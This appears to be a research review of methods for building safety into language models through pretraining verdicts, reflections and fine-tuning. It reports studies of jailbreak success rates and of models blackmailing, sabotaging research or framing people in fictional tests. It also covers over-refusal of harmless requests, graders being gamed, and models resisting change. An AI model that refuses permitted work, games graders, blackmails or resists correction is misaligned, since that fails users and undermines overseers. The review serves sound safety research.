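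Ri and colleagues stress that an early decision is not in itself a failure, since many requests are clear. The concern is that further reasoning did not reliably correct mistakes. Turning reasoning on left the usual outcome unchanged for 70% to 97% of prompts, and no model became better at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. Most of the safety methods they tested made models refuse both kinds of request more often.

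A safe answer can also follow from poor reasoning. In *SAVeR²*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested the 671-billion-parameter model DeepSeek-R1 on a benchmark that grades its safety reasoning as well as its answers. Its answers were safe 94.6% of the time, but its reasoning passed only 38.0% of the time. The researchers then trained it with separate rewards for assessing the request, avoiding harmful content, keeping the reasoning consistent with the answer, and being useful. Safe answers rose to 98.8% and sound reasoning to 73.0%.

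In a smaller model, the same method caused the model to refuse 47.7% of harmless requests, compared with 4.7% for the original model. Adding harmless requests to the training, and rewarding the model for recognising them as harmless, reduced this to 22.3%, while safety fell only from 99.0% to 96.1%. This is evidence of somewhat better judgement, because the model had to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones to do well on both measures. The improvement in reasoning scores is harder to interpret. A language model graded the reasoning during training, so the trained model may partly have learned to write assessments that graders accept.

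## Do judgements written into pretraining text produce lasting values?

Safety fine-tuning starts after a model has learned most of what it knows, and it often changes little beyond the opening of an answer. Several research groups therefore write judgements into the pretraining text and train the model to predict them like any other words.

Korbak and colleagues put their control tokens before each segment. If the judgement comes after the segment instead, the model has to read the segment to predict it. For a segment x and a label c, both orders describe the same joint probability:

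p(c) p(x | c) = p(x) p(c | x)

Putting the label before the text trains the model on p(x | c), the text that goes with each label, while putting it after trains the model on p(c | x), the label that fits the text. In the Wi-Fi answer, a "bad" token before the second sentence helps the model predict "idiot". If the "bad" verdict comes after that sentence instead, it can't help predict "idiot", and the model must recognise the insult to predict the verdict.

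A "good" token can change what a model writes, but a model that has learned to add verdicts may write exactly what it would have written anyway and then judge it. The verdict then protects the user only if it triggers some action, such as the model stopping. Researchers hope that a model that has practised judging throughout pretraining might also come to prefer what it judges to be good, because the same parameters write the text and judge it.

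### Tags scattered through harmful text

In *Safety Pretraining* (2025), Maini, Goyal and colleagues inserted a warning tag at random positions in harmful passages, but never in safe text. The tags made up about 5% of the harmful passages' length. The ordinary loss includes the tag, so the model learns to predict it.

A well-trained model's probability for the tag then works as a running estimate of harm. If the tag comes next at 5% of positions in harmful passages and never in safe ones, then

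p(tag next | text so far) ≈ 0.05 × p(passage is harmful | text so far)

A tag probability of 0.01 therefore means that the model assigns a 20% probability to the passage being harmful. Training with one label per passage thus produces a score at every token. However, most of the tags teach the model little about harm. A harmful passage of 500 tokens contains about 25 tags, and all but the first come after another tag. Since tags never appear in safe text, the model can predict the later tags from the first one, without using the passage's content.

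The developers use the tag in a method called SafeBeam, which keeps several candidate continuations of an answer and regularly discards those the tag is most likely to follow. The tag doesn't have to appear in the answer for this to work.

Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) used the same tags to study timing in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* They also rewrote harmful passages to explain the danger, and turned the worst ones into conversations in which an assistant refuses. They pretrained four models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens. They introduced this material to one model at the start, to another after 20% of training and to a third after 60%. Until then, those models trained only on safe text. The fourth trained only on safe text throughout.

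The best starting point depended on how the finished model generated text.

| Test | Safest start, ordinary sampling | Safest start, SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After fine-tuning on conversations | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After further fine-tuning on mathematics | About 20% | 0% |
| Prompts optimised to defeat the model | No clear difference | 20% or 60% |

Under ordinary sampling, the model pretrained only on safe text was the least safe of the four before fine-tuning. Sam and colleagues suggest that a model benefits from learning general language before training on safety material, but that SafeBeam needs a strong association between the tag and harmful text, which takes longer to build. In support, a simple classifier separated safe from harmful text more cleanly when it used the internal activity of models that had started training on safety material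 early, especially those trained with tags.

Models that started earlier also saw more safety material, a confound the researchers acknowledge. They reply that more material did not consistently make models safer. This is a fair answer for ordinary sampling, where intermediate start times did best, but a weaker one for most of the SafeBeam results, where the model that saw the most tags was also the safest. The tests measured responses to harmful requests, so they provide little evidence about how a model weighs one value against another.

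### A verdict after every hundred words

In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) argue that a random tag isn't really a judgement, since it may come before the harmful text it marks. Their method, Safety Reflection Pretraining, splits each document into segments of at most 100 words and puts a verdict after each one. A small safety classifier decides whether the verdict is "safe" or "unsafe". An unsafe verdict also names the kind of harm and is followed by an end-of-text marker, so the model learns to stop there. The fine-tuning examples have the same format, with an extra verdict on the user's request before the answer.

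The researchers first tested the method in a synthetic world of invented drugs and medical outcomes, where they could define harm exactly. A model may describe a drug's effect, even a dangerous one, because patients ask about side effects. It may also name a drug that produces a harmless outcome, but not one that produces a harmful outcome, since naming it would tell someone how to hurt another person.

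In this world, a model can learn to give forbidden answers even from filtered text. Suppose a developer removes every statement of the form "heart failure can be caused by drug B". The model still reads "drug B leads to heart failure", and it learns from harmless examples how to reword such statements so that the outcome comes before the drug. It can combine the two to give the forbidden answer. Li and colleagues trained models with 135 million parameters on differently prepared versions of the text, then measured how often attacks drew out forbidden answers.

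| Pretraining text | Attack success at time of use | Attack success after harmless fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden statements removed | 30.6% | 43.2% |
| Forbidden statements rewritten as warnings | 43.0% | 62.0% |
| All mentions of harmful outcomes removed | Close to 0 | Close to 0 |
| Forbidden statements removed, verdicts added | 7.6% | 2.2% |

Removing all mentions of harmful outcomes cut accuracy on permitted questions from 73.5% to 53.9%, while the model with verdicts scored 75.0%. Its fine-tuning examples also contained verdicts, which could explain some of its advantage over filtering. But when verdicts appeared only in fine-tuning, an attack succeeded 44.2% of the time, compared with 7.6% against the full method, so pretraining on verdicts accounted for most of the difference in this world.

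The difference was smaller on real text. The researchers pretrained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of educational web pages, and added verdicts in pretraining, fine-tuning, both or neither. The table shows how often the models, when under attack, complied with harmful requests from three test sets, HEx-PHI, DirectHarm4 and AdvBench.

| Verdicts in | HEx-PHI | DirectHarm4 | AdvBench |
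|---|---|---|---|
| Neither stage | 64.2% | 21.2% | 35.7% |
| Pretraining only | 65.5% | 22.4% | 60.2% |
| Fine-tuning only | 17.7% | 4.9% | 7.4% |
| Both stages | 7.5% | 2.9% | 1.6% |

Verdicts in fine-tuning produced most of the improvement, and verdicts in pretraining then reduced the remaining failures by 40% to 80%. Without matching fine-tuning, pretraining on verdicts gave no protection. The model had learned to judge text, but ordinary fine-tuning taught it a format without verdicts.

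Pretraining on verdicts did make the model a better judge. It recognised 91.2% of unsafe responses when verdicts appeared in both pretraining and fine-tuning, compared with 80.4% when they appeared only in fine-tuning, though its precision fell from 97.8% to 94.9%. The advantage narrowed as models grew from 135 million to 4 billion parameters. Larger models seem to learn more about harm from the fine-tuning examples alone. The method did not make the 1.7-billion-parameter model noticeably less capable or less willing to answer harmless requests.

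These figures describe a model that detects harm and stops. In the paper's examples of success, the model complies with the attacker for a few words or half a sentence, then writes an "unsafe" verdict and ends the answer. This is useful, but the model still begins the harmful answer, so it is closer to having a built-in monitor than to having no tendency to help the attacker.

The habit of writing verdicts is also easy to lose, so the verdicts had not produced a value robust enough to survive further training. Without safeguards, the model's compliance with harmful requests rose to 79.5% after fine-tuning on harmful answers, and from zero to 20.8% after harmless fine-tuning. With two safeguards, compliance after harmful fine-tuning was 7%, compared with more than 75% for an ordinary model and the one from *Safety Pretraining*. Li and colleagues assumed that a company controls the fine-tuning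 and applies both safeguards. It mixes about 30 of the model's original examples into the customer's data, and its software starts every answer with the marker that opens a verdict.

### How often should the verdicts come?

Li and colleagues also varied the length of the segments, so theirs is the only experiment here that directly tests granularity. They trained models with 360 million parameters on 25 billion tokens, and each model used the same segment length in pretraining and fine-tuning. The figures again show how often the models complied with harmful requests under attack.

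| Maximum segment length | HEx-PHI | DirectHarm4 | AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 words | 21.2% | 4.4% | 0.7% |
| 200 words | 27.0% | 29.8% | 22.0% |
| 300 words | 39.4% | 24.2% | 30.7% |
| 1,000 words | 33.0% | 6.4% | 23.8% |

The shortest segments did best on all three sets. The researchers conclude that frequent verdicts force the model to keep taking safety into account. However, 1,000-word segments did better than 300-word segments on every set and nearly matched 100-word segments on DirectHarm4. If finer judgements steadily improved the model's values, compliance should rise steadily with segment length.

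Shorter segments also change how the finished model behaves. A model that judges itself every 100 words can stop a harmful answer early, while one that judges itself every 1,000 words may finish the answer first. The model with shorter segments also trains on about ten times as many verdicts. An experimenter could test whether finer verdicts change what a model tends to write by switching off the verdicts in all four models and comparing their answers. Another test could give every model the same number of verdicts, both in training and in use, but vary the length of text each verdict is based on.

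### Reflections in the assistant's own voice

A one-word verdict does not explain why a passage is good or bad. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) added short reflections that give reasons. They wrote a constitution of 35 articles on subjects such as honesty, autonomy and the use of power. A language model then read part of a document and wrote a first-person reflection on it, citing any relevant articles. After a sales guide that recommends shaming customers into buying, for example, the model might write that people deserve reasons rather than pressure, and cite the article on manipulation.

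About 10% of the documents received a reflection, including every document that a classifier marked as harmful and an equal quantity of harmless text. The classifier often raised false alarms. When a stronger model checked a sample of documents marked as severely harmful, it judged 61% to be harmless. Reflections averaged 53 tokens and added only 0.55% to the training text.

A special token before each reflection signals that the assistant is speaking. The model is not trained to predict this token, so it works like a control token for the speaker. The model is trained to predict the reflection, but the rest of the document can't use the reflection as context. The reflection can therefore affect how the model writes ordinary text only by changing the model's parameters. The same token opens every answer in fine-tuning and in use.

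The researchers call the intended result a persona, meaning traits and values that stay consistent across one speaker's texts. In their view, pretraining teaches a model to imitate many speakers, and fine-tuning builds the assistant from them. Reflections provide one suitable speaker. Fine-tuning then has to attach the assistant to that speaker, a step they call persona binding.

The experiment used five models with 3 billion parameters, pretrained on 500 billion tokens. One had no reflections, one had the loss masked on harmful documents, one had reflections throughout, one had them only in the final stage of pretraining, and one had them in both periods. All five then received the same fine-tuning on 300,000 conversations, with answers written to fit the constitution.

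### What early reflections changed

The first test had 678 questions, each with four possible actions, only one of which fit the constitution. The model with early reflections answered 66.7% correctly, compared with 55.2% for the model with none. A harder set was the 217 questions that a small outside model usually got wrong.

The second test used dilemmas that the training had not covered. In one, an AI discovers fabricated results in the trial of a life-saving drug and must either report them or hide them so that patients keep getting the drug. The researchers counted how often a model preferred a harmful option, such as deceiving people or seeking power. The table gives the advantage of early reflections in percentage points. The smaller models had 1.7 billion parameters and trained on 100 billion tokens.

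| Test | Over late reflections, small / large | Over no reflections, small / large |
|---|---|---|
| Dilemmas (fewer harmful choices) | 4 / 19 | 2 / 18 |
| Harder constitution questions | 7 / 14 | 6 / 18 |

At the larger scale, models given reflections late in training did no better on the dilemmas than models given none. Models given reflections early also ranked truthfulness and justice first, while the others ranked learning and creativity first. This is the best evidence so far that a judgement in pretraining text can change a model's choices in unfamiliar situations.

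The effect was nearly absent in the small models. Minder and colleagues infer that it grows with the amount of pretraining, but they have only two data points, and the numbers of parameters and tokens changed together. They also trained each version only once, so their confidence intervals don't include the variation between training runs. They are now testing the method at larger scale.

The researchers read each choice from the probabilities the model gave to the options, because models this small often hedge or refuse when they answer freely. The results therefore show which action a model gives the higher probability, which may not be the action it would take as an agent. A check found only 43% of the benchmark's risk labels clearly correct, so the researchers kept only the dilemmas with correct labels. The models ranked in the same order with or without the excluded dilemmas.

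In one category, contrary to the general result, the model with no reflections was the least likely to choose options in which an AI resists people's attempts to change it. Training on a constitution about honesty and fairness evidently doesn't make a model accept correction, so a developer who wants that would have to teach and test it separately.

The models that saw reflections late, or both early and late, did resist attacks better than the model that saw them only early. This is compatible with Sam and colleagues' finding that safety material didn't have to be present from the start to protect a model under ordinary sampling. Refusing harmful requests and choosing well in a dilemma seem to depend on different parts of training.

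### The reflections need matching fine-tuning

Early reflections had little effect before fine-tuning. On the constitution questions, the model trained with them scored 52.1% and the model trained without them scored 49.3%, a difference that could be due to chance. On the dilemmas, the gap was 2.8 points before fine-tuning and 18.2 points after.

The extra benefit of early reflections on the dilemmas depended on fine-tuning that matched the reflections. It largely disappeared when Minder and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning with the same prompts but with the original datasets' answers, which were not written to fit the constitution. Changing only the special token that opens an answer made little difference. A model may learn a judgement in pretraining but not apply it as an assistant. This would also explain why Li and colleagues found no benefit from verdicts in pretraining alone.

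To check whether anything came directly from pretraining, the researchers took five articles in turn and removed every fine-tuning example that cited each one. The model with early reflections still cited the missing article at 21% of its usual rate on average, while the model without reflections never cited it.

This shows that something learned in pretraining carried over to the assistant, but it is weak evidence about how the assistant behaves. The model without reflections had never seen the article's number, so it could hardly have cited the article, but it might still have acted as the article requires. The model with reflections might cite an article on manipulation and then manipulate. A stronger test would remove an article from fine-tuning and compare the two models' choices on questions about it.

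### Do the values last?

Minder and colleagues tried to break the link between the assistant and the persona by replacing the chat format used in fine-tuning with a plain dialogue and, separately, by disabling the part of the network's internal activity that drives refusals. Both changes removed much of the models' resistance to harmful requests, and the models trained with reflections lost the most. The models' choices on the constitution questions and dilemmas were affected much less, and the models with early reflections kept their lead. Those choices therefore don't depend on the mechanism that produces refusals, as one would expect if safety training mostly changes how answers begin.

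Further training on 60,000 chemistry examples did more damage, and every model made worse choices on both tests of values. The models with early reflections still did better than the others on these tests. But compliance with one set of harmful requests rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, and early reflections had no clear benefit there. Mixing in 3,000 of the original safety examples restored both values and refusals in all the models.

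The chemistry examples were unrelated to the constitution. In the earlier study of ship dispatchers by Baines and colleagues, a small number of examples that contradicted the charter overrode it. Minder and colleagues did not test such examples, and they leave open whether the persona survives reinforcement learning. So far, early reflections have given a model a head start that harmless training reduces but doesn't erase.

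### Which part of a reflection matters?

Smaller models trained with early reflections scored 37% on the constitution questions, while those trained without reflections scored 26%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Replacing the reflections with neutral summaries removed most of the gain, so extra text about a document isn't enough. Third-person reflections did about as well as none, which suggests that a judgement has to come from the speaker that the assistant will later become.

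Other variants gave mixed results. Reflecting only on harmful documents, or only on harmless ones, weakened both the constitution score and resistance to attacks. Explanations of why the assistant would refuse improved choices in the dilemmas but lowered the other scores. Moving the reflection to the end of the document slightly improved choices in the dilemmas but clearly lowered the constitution score. Since the effect on dilemmas hardly appears in models this small, these experiments can't show which part of a reflection produced the 19-point gain in larger models.

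Early reflections may have worked better than late ones partly because the model learned each document and its reflection together. When the researchers masked the loss on harmful documents but kept it on the reflections, the constitution score fell nearly to the level of a model with no reflections. The late model learned its reflections under a similar mask, because it had already trained on the documents and they now served only as context. A late stage that trained on new documents along with their reflections would separate this effect from the effect of timing.

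### Teaching reasons

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic found that reasons matter in fine-tuning too. They tested Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional situations where it could reach a goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime, and it misbehaved in 22% of cases. They then fine-tuned it on about 10,000 examples of the assistant behaving well in situations closely resembling the test, but misbehaviour fell only to 15%.

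The researchers next wrote new answers using instructions that encouraged the assistant to discuss its values, then removed the instructions before training. The assistant behaved well in both sets of answers, but in the new set it more often explained why. Misbehaviour fell to about 3%. The result was similar when every dataset had 8,000 conversations, so the quantity of data doesn't explain it. The instructions may also have improved the answers in other ways, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the added reasons.

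A third dataset had no situations like those in the test. Users asked for advice about their own ethical dilemmas, and the assistant answered carefully, in line with Anthropic's constitution for the model. Three million tokens of this advice worked as well as 85 million tokens of the other kind, and the model also did better on a broader test of its conduct. When the researchers left out the last step, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution more closely, misbehaviour was 19%. Advice about dilemmas was therefore not enough by itself, and most of the difference came from the quality of the answers.

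They also trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about AI systems that behave well, before fine-tuning it on conversations. With a large set of these documents and stories, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning, but Minder and colleagues have not yet tested whether the effects of their reflections do too. In a result that resembles persona binding, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much better when the AI in the story was called Claude than when it had another name, so some of its good conduct was specific to the Claude character.

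Chloe Li and colleagues (2026) took a similar approach in *Model Spec Midtraining*. According to *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (Liu, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026), Li's team trained on documents about a model that follows a written specification, which helped the effects of later training on a single principle spread to the rest of the specification.

None of this work scores tokens separately, but an explanation can state what a score leaves implicit. If an assistant refuses to blackmail an engineer and says that a threat would wrong him whatever the goal, the text distinguishes the reason for the refusal from other details of the story, such as the names, the office and the computer system. If the example shows only the refusal, the model has to infer which features mattered.

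### Separating unit, timing, content and fine-tuning

These experiments differ in several ways, so comparisons within a paper are more useful than comparisons between papers. Even within a paper, most comparisons change something besides the factor being tested.

| Question | Best comparison | What else changed |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | Verdicts every 100 to 1,000 words (Li and colleagues) | Number of verdicts, and how soon the model could stop |
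| Timing | Early or late reflections (Minder and colleagues) | Whether the model learned each document together with its reflection |
| Timing | Safety material from 0%, 20% or 60% (Sam and colleagues) | Amount of safety material |
| Content | Reflections or neutral summaries (Minder and colleagues) | Little, but only small models |
| Content | Good conduct with or without reasons (Kutasov and colleagues) | General quality of the answers |
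| Fine-tuning | Answers that match the reflections, or the original answers (Minder and colleagues) | Length of the answers |

The strongest evidence is for the need for matching fine-tuning. Two groups independently found that a judgement learned in pretraining had little effect without it. There is also fairly good evidence that including reasons helps, both in reflections and in fine-tuning. The effect of timing depends on the behaviour, as early signals were better for choices in dilemmas but later ones were enough for refusals.

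The evidence is weakest on how much text each judgement should cover. The only experiment that varied this measured compliance under attack, not values. The largest change in values came from one reflection per document, which is coarser than the sentence labels of Korbak and colleagues. Nobody has tested whether more frequent reflections would work better. That experiment would need to compare one long reflection per document with several short ones, keeping the total length of the reflections and the fine-tuning the same.

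### Training on one value changes others

A model can also learn more from a single judgement than its author intended. According to Liu and colleagues, earlier researchers found that training a model to be more empathetic can make it more likely to promote conspiracy theories. To measure such side effects, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned four base models on one value at a time, using 49 values in all, and tested each resulting model on 66 values drawn from Anthropic's constitution. They taught each value through either preferences between answers or example answers.

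The test scenarios set two values against each other. If a model acted on a value in a share a of the relevant scenarios before training and a′ afterwards, the effect of the training is

G = (a′ − a) / (1 − a) if a′ is at least a, and (a′ − a) / a otherwise

Suppose a model chooses honesty in 40% of scenarios, and training it to be kind raises this to 55%. The effect is 0.15 / 0.60 = 0.25, so the training closed a quarter of the gap to 100%. If the rate falls to 30% instead, the effect is −0.10 / 0.40 = −0.25.

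Liu and colleagues then tried to predict these effects before training. The similarity between two values' written descriptions predicted almost nothing, with a correlation of 0.05. They did better by comparing the network's internal activity when responses upheld a value with its activity when they opposed it. Values with similar patterns tended to change together, with a correlation of 0.45, about half the 0.89 possible for such a measure. A developer therefore can't tell from the wording of a constitution which of its values will strengthen each other in training.

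The same measure helped predict how firmly a model would hold a set of values. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 64 different sets of six values, then inserted an answer that violated those values into the conversation and checked whether the model returned to them. Models returned more reliably when the values in their set had similar patterns of activity, with a correlation of 0.43, while similarity between the values' descriptions had no clear relation to the result. The sets were random, so they probably included odder combinations than a developer would choose. The relation may be weaker among constitutions designed to be consistent.
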